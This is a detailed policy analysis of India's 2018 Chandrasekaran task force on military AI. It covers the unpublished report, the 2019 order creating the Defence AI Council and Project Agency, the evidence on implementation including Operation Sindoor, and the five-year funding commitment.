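# India's Chandrasekaran Task Force on military AI: outside assessments of its report and its implementation

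## The task force, its unpublished report and the 2019 order

The Chandrasekaran task force advised India's Ministry of Defence on the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) between February and June 2018. Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, who also chairs Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata business group. The task force handed over its report on 30 June 2018. On 8 February 2019 the ministry issued an order to carry out the recommendations, in which it created two new bodies, promised money for five years and told the armed forces to train people in AI. The ministry has not published the report, so outside analysts judge the task force mainly by that order and its results.

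### Origins, members and remit

The Department of Defence Production (DDP), the part of the ministry responsible for the arms industry, set up the task force by an order of 2 February 2018. The department's reasons, quoted in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, were that AI could have a "transformative impact on national security" and that it is a dual-use technology that can feed both economic growth and military superiority. Officials also had China in mind. Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge* reported that in May 2018 Ajay Kumar, then the department's secretary (its senior civil servant), pointed out that China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kumar regarded India's information technology industry as its greatest strength in the field and wanted companies and the forces to work as partners rather than just as buyer and seller.

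FORCE counted 18 members, while GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* (2018) counted 17. They included Chandrasekaran, National Cyber Security Coordinator Gulshan Rai, the head of the state-owned electronics company Bharat Electronics, and representatives of the Army, Navy, Air Force, space agency, Atomic Energy Commission and defence ministry. Other members came from universities and think tanks. One was R. Shashank Reddy, a research analyst at Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

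The Indian Ministry of Defence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a written answer to Parliament dated 21 March, summarises the remit as studying what other countries were doing, identifying India's priorities and making recommendations. 5 Dariya News' *Nirmala Sitharaman Inaugurates Workshop on AI in National Security and Defence* (2018), published two months later, gives a fuller text with eight goals, including a "tactical deterrent in the region", autonomous robots, stronger cyber defence, a check on non-state actors and the mitigation of catastrophic risk. The task force was to recommend how to make India a significant military AI power in aviation, naval and land systems and in cyber, nuclear and biological warfare, covering offence, defence and ways of countering an enemy's AI. It also had to advise on AI safety, new policies and institutions, work with start-ups in India and the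 United States, and the funding all this would need.

The task force had met twice by late May, on 10 February and 28 April. At the second meeting, members discussed programs that learn from data what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it for a human to examine, a technique that underlies many military uses of AI. They decided to hold a workshop to list possible applications, and the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, opened it on 21 May. She asked the task force to report where the forces stood on AI and what would "encourage yet regulate" their use of it, and she wanted cyber, nuclear and space matters high on the agenda. She received the final report forty days later.

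Later official accounts do not match these dates. A 2022 reply to Parliament says the task force was created in March 2018, which cannot be right because it met in February. Kumar, who was Defence Secretary by 2022, said in a speech reproduced on Rajnath Singh's website that the task force had submitted its recommendations within three months, but almost five months passed between the founding order and the handover.

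### What the 2019 order set up

The Indian Ministry of Defence's four-page order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), first creates the Defence AI Council (DAIC), a policy body under the defence minister. Its members include the three service chiefs, the Defence Secretary, the secretary of Defence Production, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO, the ministry's research arm), other senior officials, and people from industry and universities. The council gives strategic direction, handles disputes over data sharing, guides partnerships with industry and reviews whether the forces use AI ethically and safely. It is designed to be senior because changes that affect three services and several departments need someone with authority over all of them.

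The Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) is responsible for execution. The secretary of Defence Production chairs it, and its members come from the service headquarters, DRDO, universities, private industry and the defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs), which are state-owned arms and equipment companies. The agency must choose a preferred "technology stack", the common software and hardware on which developers build. It also sets standards, ranks proposed applications, ties funding to milestones and checks that projects are delivered on time and within budget.

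Under the funding clause, each service headquarters sets aside part of its annual budget for AI applications, and the ministry gives the agency a separate yearly sum for projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training. Both commitments run for five years, and the council may adjust them. The training clause requires every defence training centre and academy to offer AI courses, and calls for the service headquarters to sponsor suitable people for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates. It also encourages internships and sabbaticals at AI companies, so that the forces acquire a "critical mass" of their own data analysts and AI specialists. Another clause requires every organisation under the ministry to include AI in its strategy.

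All this is an administrative instruction, with no statute behind it and no penalty for ignoring it. In a client note dated five days after the order, the law firm ELP (2019) treated it as a first for the ministry. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, objected that the whole arrangement still rested on "internal organisational practices rather than formal legislation". Outside scrutiny therefore matters more than it would under a law that courts could enforce, and it depends on what outsiders can read.

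### What the public can read

The ministry described the report in a statement on the day it received it, and a news agency summarised the statement in Business Standard's *Report on artificial intelligence for India's defence filed* (2018). According to the summary, the task force consulted officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard, and representatives of the state-owned defence companies and the government's ordnance factories. On the report's contents, the summary repeats the terms of reference almost word for word, including the list that runs from aviation to biological warfare. Subhash Bhamre, the junior defence minister, used the same phrases soon afterwards in remarks reported by NDTV. These accounts therefore gave readers in 2018 very little information about what the task force concluded.

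The February 2019 order is public in full. The closest public substitute for the unpublished report is a list of seven "major recommendations" that Ajay Bhatt, by then a junior defence minister, gave in a written reply to Parliament on 28 March 2022. Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* carries the text. Comparing the list with the order shows which advice the ministry adopted in 2019 and which it left out or reworked.

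| Recommendation, as listed for Parliament in 2022 | Matching provision in the 2019 order |
|---|---|
| Make AI part of defence strategy | A clause binding all ministry organisations |
| Create a council and a project agency | Both created |
| Set up a data management framework, with an office and officers | None; the council gives guidance on data sharing |
| Enlarge data centres and build a central network of test beds | None; the agency's budget covers AI infrastructure in general |
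| Create a framework for industry, start-ups and intellectual property | Scattered among the duties of the council and the agency |
| Offer AI courses at all defence training institutes | A training clause |
| Set aside an AI budget each year for five years | A funding clause, with different amounts |

Bhatt gave Parliament another account that August, in the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), but it covers projects and training and adds nothing about the report. The report's full text remains unavailable, as do the AI roadmaps that the ministry drew up for each DPSU, which list the projects the state companies undertook to deliver. Ministers have told Parliament how many of those projects are complete, but the public cannot check the count without the roadmaps.

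### The case against secrecy

Surprisingly few people have complained that the report is unpublished. No explicit protest has surfaced from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), Carnegie India or the Takshashila Institution, three Indian think tanks that write regularly on military technology. No request for the report under India's right-to-information law has surfaced either, nor has an official refusal to release it. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi 2026), an ORF commentary, recounts the history of the task force but does not discuss the secrecy of its report. None of these institutions can be cited for the argument that secrecy prevents evaluation, so that argument has to rest on the documents.

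The terms of reference asked for specific recommendations on AI safety. Bhatt's list of major recommendations includes none, yet the order requires the council to review ethics and safety. The task force may have proposed that duty and Bhatt left it out as minor, or officials may have added it themselves. Bhatt's list also includes an annual sum of Rs 1,000 crore (ten billion rupees) that does not appear in the order. Without the report, outsiders cannot establish whether the ministry cut the proposal, reinterpreted it or planned to find the rest of the money elsewhere. They also lack the task force's reasoning, any timetable it proposed and any options it rejected.

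In August 2017 the commerce ministry set up a separate, civilian AI task force, which invited public comments through a website. The Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, dates the release of the task force's report to 21 March 2018, and Kamakoti, its chairman, gave the web address in a presentation. Within a week, *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision* (Reddy 2018) had praised the report's treatment of data and ethics, identified centres of excellence for research as its most practical proposal, and criticised its "perfunctory" pages on national security. Nobody could assess the defence report in this way that summer because it had not been published. OpenGov Asia, which had no published text to check, apparently confused the two reports, crediting the defence task force with a survey of nine civilian fields such as retail, education and agriculture.

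The report's secrecy is less of an obstacle to judging how the ministry carried out the advice. The order sets duties that outsiders can check, such as regular council meetings and yearly allocations, and not performing them would be a failure whatever the report said. The missing DPSU roadmaps are a bigger obstacle to judging implementation, because a count of completed projects means little without the original list, the deadlines and a definition of completion.

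*A Halting Turn* (Mukherjee 2026), published by Carnegie India in August, comes closest to a general diagnosis. Anit Mukherjee, the centre's director, writes that a "security-phobia" that is "particularly acute in India" keeps the defence establishment from drawing on civilian expertise. His subject is the military's openness to universities, companies and think tanks, and he does not mention the task force. He suggests background checks, security clearances and perhaps placing outsiders under the Official Secrets Act. These measures would let more civilians see sensitive papers but forbid them to discuss what they had read, so the report would remain unpublished. The task force had already brought civilians into the ministry's deliberations, and the public still learned almost nothing of the result.

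### Whether classification answers the criticism

The government had good reason to keep parts of the report secret. A frank answer to Sitharaman's question about where the forces stood would have exposed weaknesses, and any government would withhold advice on nuclear systems or on defeating an enemy's AI. But other governments' practice suggests that it did not need to withhold the entire document.

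On 12 February 2019, four days after India's order, the US Department of Defense released its own AI strategy, according to MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI*. It put a summary on its website but held back the full strategy. Vikramaditya (2026), a paper by an Indian naval captain, links to the summary in a footnote. The Pentagon has also published a summary of a task force's advice, which is arguably a closer comparison, because a task force advises a minister privately, while a strategy is a statement of policy written partly for show. It set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to evaluate generative AI, which produces text and images, and to recommend uses for it. The department's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) is marked "Cleared for Public Release".

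British practice is similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the department's own progress towards responsible use of AI, and a parliamentary committee has examined how well the country can develop and field military AI. Britain does withhold particular details. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the government, responding to a formal request, declined to identify a program that was helping to analyse submissions to a defence review, but cited the legal exemptions it was relying on.

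India's own conduct weakens the reply further. Gowri describes the 2025 *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap*, which is on the ministry's public website and sets out the military's needs over the next 15 years, including AI projects and their intended uses. The roadmap is meant to tell industry what the forces will want, so it need not describe current failings, as the task force's report might. Still, if the ministry can publish its future requirements, it could publish the 2018 report with the sensitive chapters removed. Bhatt's seven points already amount to a very short summary of the report, and their release has caused no apparent harm. Classification justifies cuts, but it is a poor reason to withhold the report's reasoning, costs and safety advice.

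### Who the assessors are

Carnegie India has the closest ties to the task force. Reddy disclosed his membership in both of his 2018 articles. In the second, *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, published the day after the handover, he argued that India lagged well behind the United States and China and needed new ways of buying defence technology, but he revealed none of the recommendations. His articles are useful as a participant's views, written before there was any implementation to assess.

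Kumar's connection is stronger still. He headed the DDP while the task force was at work, and the order made the holder of his post chairman of the new agency and member secretary of the council. He later had a seat on the council as Defence Secretary. After leaving government he became a nonresident senior fellow at Carnegie India, and he co-wrote its compendium *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Praise from Kumar for the 2019 arrangements would be praise for his own work, so criticism from him would carry unusual weight. These connections do not discredit Mukherjee or others at the centre, which takes no institutional positions.

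Joshi, a former journalist and now a distinguished fellow at ORF, has no known link to the task force. Neither do Adya Madhavan and Satya Sahu of Takshashila, whose *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (2024) covers military AI worldwide. All three work from public material, so their accounts have the same gaps. Joshi, for instance, writes that the government took "another year" to accept the recommendations, but the order followed the report by a little over seven months. Gowri falls somewhere between the two groups, as she is at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, a New Delhi institute close to the Air Force. That connection makes her complaint about weak enforcement more notable.

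## The council, the agency and the pace of delivery

The 2019 order split the work between a council that gives direction (DAIC) and an agency that carries it out (DAIPA). Ministers have since reported dozens of completed projects, and the Army used AI in Operation Sindoor, during the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. It is much harder to establish what the two bodies contributed to those projects or to the Army's use of AI.

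### What the council and the agency had to do

Ten officials sit on DAIC, including the defence minister, the service chiefs, the defence ministry's department heads and financial adviser, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and the head of the Integrated Defence Staff (IDS), the headquarters that coordinates the three services. The order also provides for "eminent representatives" from industry and universities, but gives no names or number.

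The council has seven duties. Besides its work on strategy, data sharing, industry and ethics, it reviews recommendations on start-ups and technology purchases, and it works with other government institutions and companies to set policies that deter misuse. It must meet twice a year, with extra meetings when needed. The order does not require it to publish minutes or report to Parliament.

Most of these duties are to guide and review. The order does not let the council cancel a service's project or force two services to share data. The minister's office carries the authority to do both, so the council's influence depends largely on whether the minister convenes it and acts on what the council hears.

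DAIPA has ten responsibilities. Besides choosing common technology, setting standards, and ranking and checking projects, it adapts operating procedures for AI work and writes policies on intellectual property and on contracts with industry partners. It also reviews plans for wider adoption with users, encourages the use of AI in existing systems where it has shown a benefit, and checks that users and developers have enough skilled people.

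Despite its name, the agency looks more like a committee. The order provides a budget but no full-time head, staff or meeting schedule. The secretary of Defence Production chairs it alongside other duties, and an additional secretary from the same department is its member secretary. That department also oversees the DPSUs, which have seats on the agency and whose projects it must judge, so the roles overlap awkwardly.

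### From a service's need to fielded use

The order's clauses imply a procedure for projects, though the order does not set one out step by step. Suppose the Navy wants software that flags ships moving in unusual ways. Naval headquarters would propose the application and set aside money from its own budget. DAIPA would rank the proposal against others and release any agency money in stages. A DRDO laboratory, a DPSU or a start-up would then build the software on the preferred stack, using the Navy's data. If it also needed Air Force data and the Air Force objected, the council would offer guidance. DAIPA would then check the delivery and review with the Navy how to extend the software from the first ship to the fleet.

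The order does not specify whether a service needs DAIPA's approval before it spends its own AI money, so a service could apparently bypass the agency. It also does not specify who tests the finished software, or how well it must perform before sailors rely on it.

It also does not exempt AI projects from ordinary procurement rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, published by the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS), retired air vice marshal Prashant Mohan (2026) puts the standard cycle for buying major equipment at five to seven years. At that speed, Mohan writes, a system bought to counter the Chinese forces of 2024 would arrive in 2030.

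The defence ministry has told a parliamentary committee that an "end-to-end pipeline" joining military experts, data scientists and engineers still "needs to be institutionalized and established", and that this would require changes to the government's financial rules. It said India also needed, among other things, test and evaluation standards, national test ranges, open technical standards and a classified data and computing network. Its evidence appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), for which defence officials testified in June 2025.

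These requests overlap imperfectly with the work DAIPA was given in 2019, since the order covers standards for development and delivery rather than for testing. They are still the best available evidence that the agency had left much of its work undone after six years, because the ministry had no reason to understate its own progress.

### Whether the two bodies have met

If the council had kept to its schedule, it would have met about 15 times by December 2026. No date, agenda or decision from any meeting of the council or DAIPA has come to light. The two replies that Ajay Bhatt, the junior defence minister, gave Parliament in 2022 describe how the ministry created the bodies, who chairs them, and the ministry's projects and training.

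This does not prove that they never met. The annual reports of the ministry or of Parliament's separate defence committee may contain a record, and officials may regard the minutes as secret. In its evidence to the Standing Committee, the ministry described future plans as "built on DAIC/DAIPA", which suggests it thinks both bodies still exist. Prashant Mohan goes further, calling them "operational since 2019", but he cites only Bhatt's reply of March 2022, which shows that the ministry created them but gives no example of their work.

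Other bodies have taken up similar tasks. According to the text of that reply in Indian Defence Industries, the services had set up their own AI subcommittee and joint working group. In October 2026 the armed forces signed a five-year agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI start-up. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) describes the agreement's aim as an "indigenous AI layer" for all three services, and Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, training and decision support among the areas covered. DAIPA's duties include choosing industry partners and common technology, but IDS headquarters signed the agreement. IDS has seats on both the council and the agency and may have consulted them.

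The creation of the Chief of Defence Staff, India's most senior military post, in 2019 may help to explain this. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a series of defence reforms to that change. The government created the post after the February order, so the original list of council members does not include it. An arrangement centred on the Department of Defence Production now has to work alongside a new joint military leadership.

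### A timeline of implementation

The ministry moved quickly at first. It issued the order within eight months of the task force's report and had roadmaps for the DPSUs six months after that. The most recent steps include an AI centre and a company AI policy for Bharat Electronics, a DPSU (New Kerala, *Defence Minister Rajnath Singh unveils mountain fire control radar*, 2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
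|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2018 | The DDP creates the task force | India's Ministry of Defence |
| June 2018 | The task force submits its report | Indian Defence Industries |
| 8 February 2019 | The order creates DAIC and DAIPA | India's Ministry of Defence |
| August 2019 | The ministry draws up AI roadmaps for the DPSUs | Joshi |
| 28 March 2022 | Bhatt reports 26 of 61 DPSU projects complete | Indian Defence Industries |
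| 11 July 2022 | The defence minister launches 75 AI products | Rajnath Singh's website |
| 1 August 2022 | Bhatt reports 40 of 70 DPSU projects complete | Press Information Bureau |
| February 2023 | The Army acquires its first offensive drone swarm | Joshi |
| October 2024 | The forces receive the ETAI Framework, guidelines on trustworthy AI | Joshi |
| May 2025 | The Army uses AI tools in Operation Sindoor | Joshi |
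| June 2025 | Defence officials testify to a parliamentary committee on AI | Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology |
| 16 February 2026 | The defence minister opens Bharat Electronics' AI centre | New Kerala |
| October 2026 | IDS headquarters signs the Sarvam agreement | Rediff |

Amita Pilania views this record favourably in *India's Approach to AI development and its utilisation in warfighting* (2026), published by the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS) in New Delhi. Pilania writes that India went from task forces to battlefield use "in under seven years", but the interval, from February 2018 to May 2025, was about seven years and three months. That is slightly longer than the ordinary procurement cycle that Prashant Mohan considers too slow for AI.

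Joshi reports that Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana told an AI summit in February 2026 that the Army had used predictive AI tools against Chinese troops in the Yangtse sector of the eastern border in December 2022. If so, the Army was using AI in operations less than four years after the order, which suggests a better pace. Rana's account does not show that the order led to this use, and the Army may have begun work on the tools before the order.

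### What the project counts measure

Between Bhatt's two replies in 2022, the share of DPSU projects that were complete rose from 43 to 57 per cent, even though the ministry had added nine projects to the list. The DPSUs had taken about two and a half years from the roadmaps to finish the first 26 projects, then reported 14 more complete in four months. The ministry held its AI exhibition during those four months, so companies may have hurried to have something to show. Many projects may also have matured at about the same time, or some of the nine additions may have been nearly finished when they joined the list.

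Neither reply defines "completed", which could mean a working prototype, a delivered order or a system in daily use. The DPSUs make equipment for the services, so a company can finish a project that no service buys.

The term covers a wide range of products. Business Standard describes three that DPSUs presented at the 2022 exhibition: speech transcription software, a monitor for tired drivers and a program that finds faulty welds in X-ray images. The shipbuilder Garden Reach, which developed the weld program, could use it in its own yard without any involvement from the forces. The article says all three products have dual-use applications, so the driver monitor could be sold to civilian buyers. Joshi describes an AI device for detecting driver fatigue in an Army display at the February 2026 summit, but does not name its maker or say how many vehicles carry it.

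The figure of 75 products cannot be added to the 40 completed projects or treated as a later count of them, because the services, DRDO, start-ups and private companies contributed to it along with the DPSUs, over four years. The article in CLAWS credits two DRDO laboratories with more than 75 products, which appears to be a misreading of the same figure.

A larger but less well-sourced total appears in an undated article by Mohd Asif, a research intern, for IMPRI, an Indian policy institute. Asif writes that the ministry had identified 106 projects, of which 40 had produced finished products "integrated into various defense applications". He cites no source for the number, though the article's references include the ministry's annual report for 2023–24. Bhatt also gave a figure of 40 in August 2022, but did not mention integration. Asif also includes the government's ordnance factories, so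 the 106 may cover more organisations than Bhatt's 70. The number should not be used to calculate a completion rate until an official document confirms it.

The order requires DAIPA to review whether projects arrive on time, within budget and at high quality, and then how widely users adopt them. Parliament would learn far more from a table of those four facts for each project than from a single total.

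Shimona Mohan's chapter on Indian defence AI, *Passive Ambitions, Active Limitations* (2024), finds no monitoring or evaluation data that would show whether the systems work as intended. She relies partly on an off-the-record conversation with one unnamed policy expert, which readers cannot check. But the ministry's evidence to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology supports her. The ministry said that a lack of digitised data was making AI systems perform poorly once deployed, and it listed "logging and monitoring post deployment" among its plans for dealing with such problems. Officials evidently know of failures in the field but have published no figures on them.

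### Operation Sindoor as evidence

Operation Sindoor is the most important part of the case for success. Most of what the public knows about AI in the operation comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, then the Army's Director General of Information Systems. He said in October 2025 that AI had combined data from many sensors and sources in real time, and that the Army had used 23 applications.

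CLAWS and Joshi describe several of them. The Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System identified threats and ranked them by priority. Other tools forecast the weather and modelled likely events. Trinetra, working with an Army system called Project Sanjay, gave commanders a single picture of operations and intelligence.

Joshi concludes that the operation "offered significant validation" for plans the Army had been carrying out since 2019. Pilania's article, published three months later, makes the same judgement in nearly the same words, so the two should count as one opinion. The defence minister has also cited the operation as a successful use of AI, according to Republic World's *'AI Like Bhasmasur, Can't Just See Rosy Picture'*. As chairman of DAIC, the minister has an obvious interest in that conclusion, as Sahni does in the performance of the Army's systems.

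The evidence shows that AI tools had moved beyond exhibitions and that soldiers used them in combat, which a completion count could not establish. It does not show how much the tools helped, because neither article gives error rates, cases in which a tool misled its users, or a comparison with how staff would have managed without the tools. Prashant Mohan cites an article whose headline credits AI with a "94% precision edge" in the operation, but does not explain what the percentage measures.

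The outcome of the conflict cannot fill this gap. A Hoover Institution chapter (2026) calls India's performance "superficially impressive but strategically ineffectual" and warns against treating it as a reason for confidence about China. That judgement covers the whole campaign, which could have achieved little even if its software worked well. The warning is relevant because the DDP's secretary had China in mind when the task force began work, and a short conflict with Pakistan is a limited test of readiness for a stronger opponent.

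No published account traces any of the tools to DAIPA. Joshi and Pilania name them without saying who built or paid for them, and Joshi attributes the underlying plans to the Army. Where the origins of military AI systems are public, a service has usually worked with a partner it chose itself. The Army developed a logistics platform with a government geospatial institute and bought its drone swarm from NewSpace Research and Technologies, a Bengaluru start-up. The Air Force's UDAAN unit writes its own planning software.

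The Sindoor tools therefore most likely came from the Army's own programmes. DAIPA could still have helped with money, data preparation or training, and a list of the projects it has funded would show whether it did. Until the ministry releases one, the operation is good evidence that the Army adopted AI, but very weak evidence that it did so because of the 2019 arrangements.

### Silos and the missing centre

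In the broadest criticism of the system, Shimona Mohan argues that India has no central decision-making body for defence AI, and that the ministry, the DPSUs, DRDO and the three services each develop and control their own systems. Companies, universities and civil society have only a limited and largely one-way relationship with the government. Her chapter records the creation of DAIC and DAIPA, so she evidently does not think they fill the gap. The order supports her on this point, since it gives the council mainly advisory duties and leaves each service in control of its own AI money.

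Amoha Basrur repeats the argument in a chapter of the ORF collection *India's AI Imperative* (Nandi, Chandola and Sarma, 2025), but cites Mohan for it, so the chapter is not independent confirmation. Basrur explains that separate organisations may duplicate each other's work and cannot easily pool resources. Basrur also says that the services keep data in separate stores, often in forms that computers cannot read, and proposes a dedicated military AI strategy under the Chief of Defence Staff and IDS headquarters.

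*National Security: India's Critical AI Moment*, Sameer Patil's chapter in the same volume, is about policing and mentions the council and the agency only as background. Patil's point that the performance of AI systems is difficult to compare without standard benchmarks also applies to the military.

The more favourable writers also say that the services work in silos. Prashant Mohan credits India's military AI with "tangible operational credibility" but writes that the services develop AI in parallel, with little common doctrine. The article in CLAWS calls the lack of a shared data platform the "most critical gap" and proposes a joint AI command. Joshi also finds the services poorly integrated, partly because the Air Force and Navy were barely visible at the February 2026 summit. Low visibility at an exhibition is weak evidence of poor integration, because a service may have good reasons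 to keep its systems out of public view.

In March 2022 Bhatt told Parliament that the services had written data policies and appointed data management officers, as the task force had recommended. Yet the ministry later told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that military data was still fragmented, unstandardised and often compartmentalised, problems the appointments were meant to address.

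Some separation between the services is sensible, because a submarine crew and an artillery unit need different software, and a central office that had to approve every project could slow all of them down. Joshi quotes the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji on "institutional inertia" in Indian defence, and names the procurement bureaucracy as one of the causes of delay. The case for a stronger central office is much better for data formats, testing and shared computing, where differences between the three services make joint operations harder. The 2019 order gave DAIPA responsibility for common technology and standards, but the ministry was still asking for much of this when its officials appeared before Parliament's committee in 2025.

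## The money promised and the money traced

In its 2019 order, the ministry promised Rs 2,000 crore for military AI over five years, about 240 million US dollars at 2023 rates. Many accounts give a much smaller figure because they leave out the money the services had to contribute from their own budgets. Critics have called the funding too small since the week the ministry issued the order. The ministry has published very little that would show whether anyone spent the money.

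### Two funding lines

India's Ministry of Defence set both of the order's funding lines at Rs 100 crore a year. Each of the three service headquarters finds that amount in its own budget, and the ministry gives the same amount to DAIPA, so the sum is:

- Services: 3 × Rs 100 crore = Rs 300 crore a year
- DAIPA: Rs 100 crore a year
- Total: Rs 400 crore a year, or Rs 2,000 crore over five years

The services' share, three quarters of the total, was not extra money. Each headquarters had to cut other spending or count AI work it was already planning. The order does not define an AI application, so counting such work would have been easy.

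DAIPA's Rs 100 crore had to cover all "MoD Organisations", meaning the three services, the Coast Guard, DRDO and its laboratories, the ordnance factories, the quality assurance directorates and the DPSUs.

No evidence has emerged that the council (DAIC) adjusted these sums. In August 2022, Ajay Bhatt still gave the figure as Rs 100 crore a year in the reply carried by the Press Information Bureau. He attributed it to the Department of Defence Production and did not mention the services' Rs 300 crore.

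### Conflicting readings of the figure

Bhatt said in a March 2022 reply in Indian Defence Industries that the task force had recommended Rs 1,000 crore a year. He then described the order without saying how much money it provided, so a reader who sees only the reply could easily mistake the recommendation for a decision. The order provides two fifths of the recommended amount.

Shimona Mohan's 2024 chapter appears to make this mistake. She writes that in 2022 the ministry announced an AI budget of INR 10 billion (Rs 1,000 crore) a year, and cites the government's release of that reply. She copied the amount correctly, but the task force had recommended it in 2018 and the ministry had ordered less.

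Her percentage is wrong for a different reason. She puts INR 10 billion at "less than 0.002%" of the 2023–24 defence budget of INR 5.94 trillion. The ratio is about 0.0017, or 0.17 per cent, so she seems to have added the percentage sign without multiplying by 100. The chapter also gets the scale of DRDO's 2023–24 budget wrong, putting it at INR 23 billion. Parliament's Standing Committee on Defence, which examines the ministry's budget, gives Rs 23,264 crore, or about INR 233 billion, in its report *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

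By the order's figures, DAIPA's allocation was about 0.017 per cent of the 2023–24 budget, and all four allocations together were about 0.067 per cent. That is still tiny, but more than thirty times the share Mohan gives.

In *Integrating AI in India's Defence Sector*, an article for the UK-based institute BISI, Thakur (2024) writes that the ministry has marked INR 100 crore for DAIPA "over the next five years". This sounds like a single sum for the whole period, which would make the total much lower, but the amount in the order is clearly annual. The article appeared in June 2024, after the five years that began in 2019 had ended. Thakur probably repeated older wording, since no second five-year grant has come to light.

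| Reading | Per year | Over five years | Share of 2023–24 defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur, read as one sum for the whole term | Rs 20 crore | Rs 100 crore | 0.003% |
| The order, DAIPA's line only | Rs 100 crore | Rs 500 crore | 0.017% |
| The order, both lines | Rs 400 crore | Rs 2,000 crore | 0.067% |
| The task force's recommendation | Rs 1,000 crore | Rs 5,000 crore | 0.17% |

### Whether the sum was too small

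The first published criticism came in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Indian Defence Services* (2019), a client note by the law firm Economic Laws Practice. The firm called Rs 100 crore a year "an understated assumption" for one of the world's largest forces and wrote that the budget would have to rise significantly within a couple of years. It mentioned only DAIPA's budget, which was a quarter of the money. That budget had not risen by August 2022.

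Mohan calls the AI budget a "paltry sum" and compares it with the INR 15 billion the government set aside in 2023 to promote digital payments. That is one and a half times her figure for defence AI and nearly four times the order's figure of Rs 400 crore, so correcting her number strengthens her argument.

A share of the whole defence budget is a poor test, however, because salaries and pensions take up so much of it. The four allocations come to about 0.25 per cent of the INR 1.62 trillion that Mohan gives for capital spending in 2023–24. Software also costs far less than ships or aircraft, so a low share does not necessarily mean that little work is being done.

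The ministry told the Standing Committee on Defence that DRDO had completed 221 projects between 2020 and 2025 for Rs 9,576 crore, an average of about Rs 43 crore each. At that price DAIPA could have paid for two projects a year, with a little left over for data, computers and training. All four allocations together, Rs 400 crore a year, would have covered about nine. Many of the DRDO projects were missiles, guns and radars, and a program that sorts images or predicts engine faults should be cheaper, so the money could have supported a respectable number of applications.

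The sum looks much less adequate for infrastructure. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's civilian AI programme, has a budget of Rs 4,563 crore for a shared computing system with at least 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. That figure, from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, is more than twice what the order promised over five years. The forces may not need a system of that size, but the task force had recommended bigger data centres and a central network of test beds, and Rs 100 crore a year would barely have begun to pay for them.

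Critics also compare India's spending on military AI with China's. A brief from the Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, cites an October 2021 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the Chinese military spends 1.6 to 2.7 billion dollars a year on AI. The order's Rs 400 crore is about 48 million dollars, so the Chinese figure is 33 to 56 times as large. This ratio overstates the gap because the Georgetown figure covers all Chinese military spending on AI research and procurement, while the order's figure leaves out whatever India spends on AI through its other defence programmes.

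### What the agency and the services spent

Parliament approves a budget estimate before the year begins, the government revises it during the year, and the accounts later record what departments spent. The sums can differ widely. In 2020–21, a pandemic year and the second of the order's five-year term, DRDO asked for Rs 23,457 crore, started with Rs 19,327 crore and finished with an allocation of Rs 16,146 crore, according to the Standing Committee on Defence.

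No similar series has been found for the order's money. In August 2022 Bhatt described the money as "earmarked", meaning that officials had set it aside but had not necessarily spent it. His two replies that year give no spending figures for DAIPA or any of the services.

An allocation of Rs 100 crore is hard to find in the defence budget unless the ministry lists it separately. The services' money comes from two grants, which in 2026–27 provide Rs 365,479 crore for running costs and Rs 219,306 crore for capital spending. DAIPA's money probably comes from a third grant, the ministry's civil budget of Rs 28,555 crore.

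The civilian programme shows what Parliament can learn when spending figures are published. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years. According to the news site ThePrint, a parliamentary committee found that the mission spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25, about 11 per cent of that year's revised estimate of Rs 173 crore. The figure is embarrassing for the government, but it shows that the mission's immediate problem is using its money rather than getting more.

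DAIPA may have had the same problem, but there is no good reason to assume it did. The Defence Secretary told the defence committee in February 2026 that the ministry had already used more than 80 per cent of that year's capital allocation. The ministry can evidently spend quickly, but most of its capital budget goes to major equipment bought through established procedures. DAIPA was a new body without full-time staff and had to write its own procedures.

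Departments generally return unspent money at the end of the financial year, so any delay would have reduced the total available to DAIPA. If it spent only Rs 30 crore in its first year, the other Rs 70 crore would not have carried over to the second. The five-year total of Rs 500 crore was therefore the most DAIPA could spend.

Takshashila Institution's *New Tech, New Tenacity, Old Tensions?* (2026) traces the defence committee's repeated calls for a military modernisation fund that would keep unspent money from one year to the next, and the government's repeated refusals between 2017 and 2024. The Finance Ministry argued that Parliament would still have to approve withdrawals every year, so the money would not be automatically available. Officials also objected that the fund would leave money idle while other parts of government needed it, go against the spirit of the constitution's rules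 on public revenue, and lead other ministries to ask for the same treatment.

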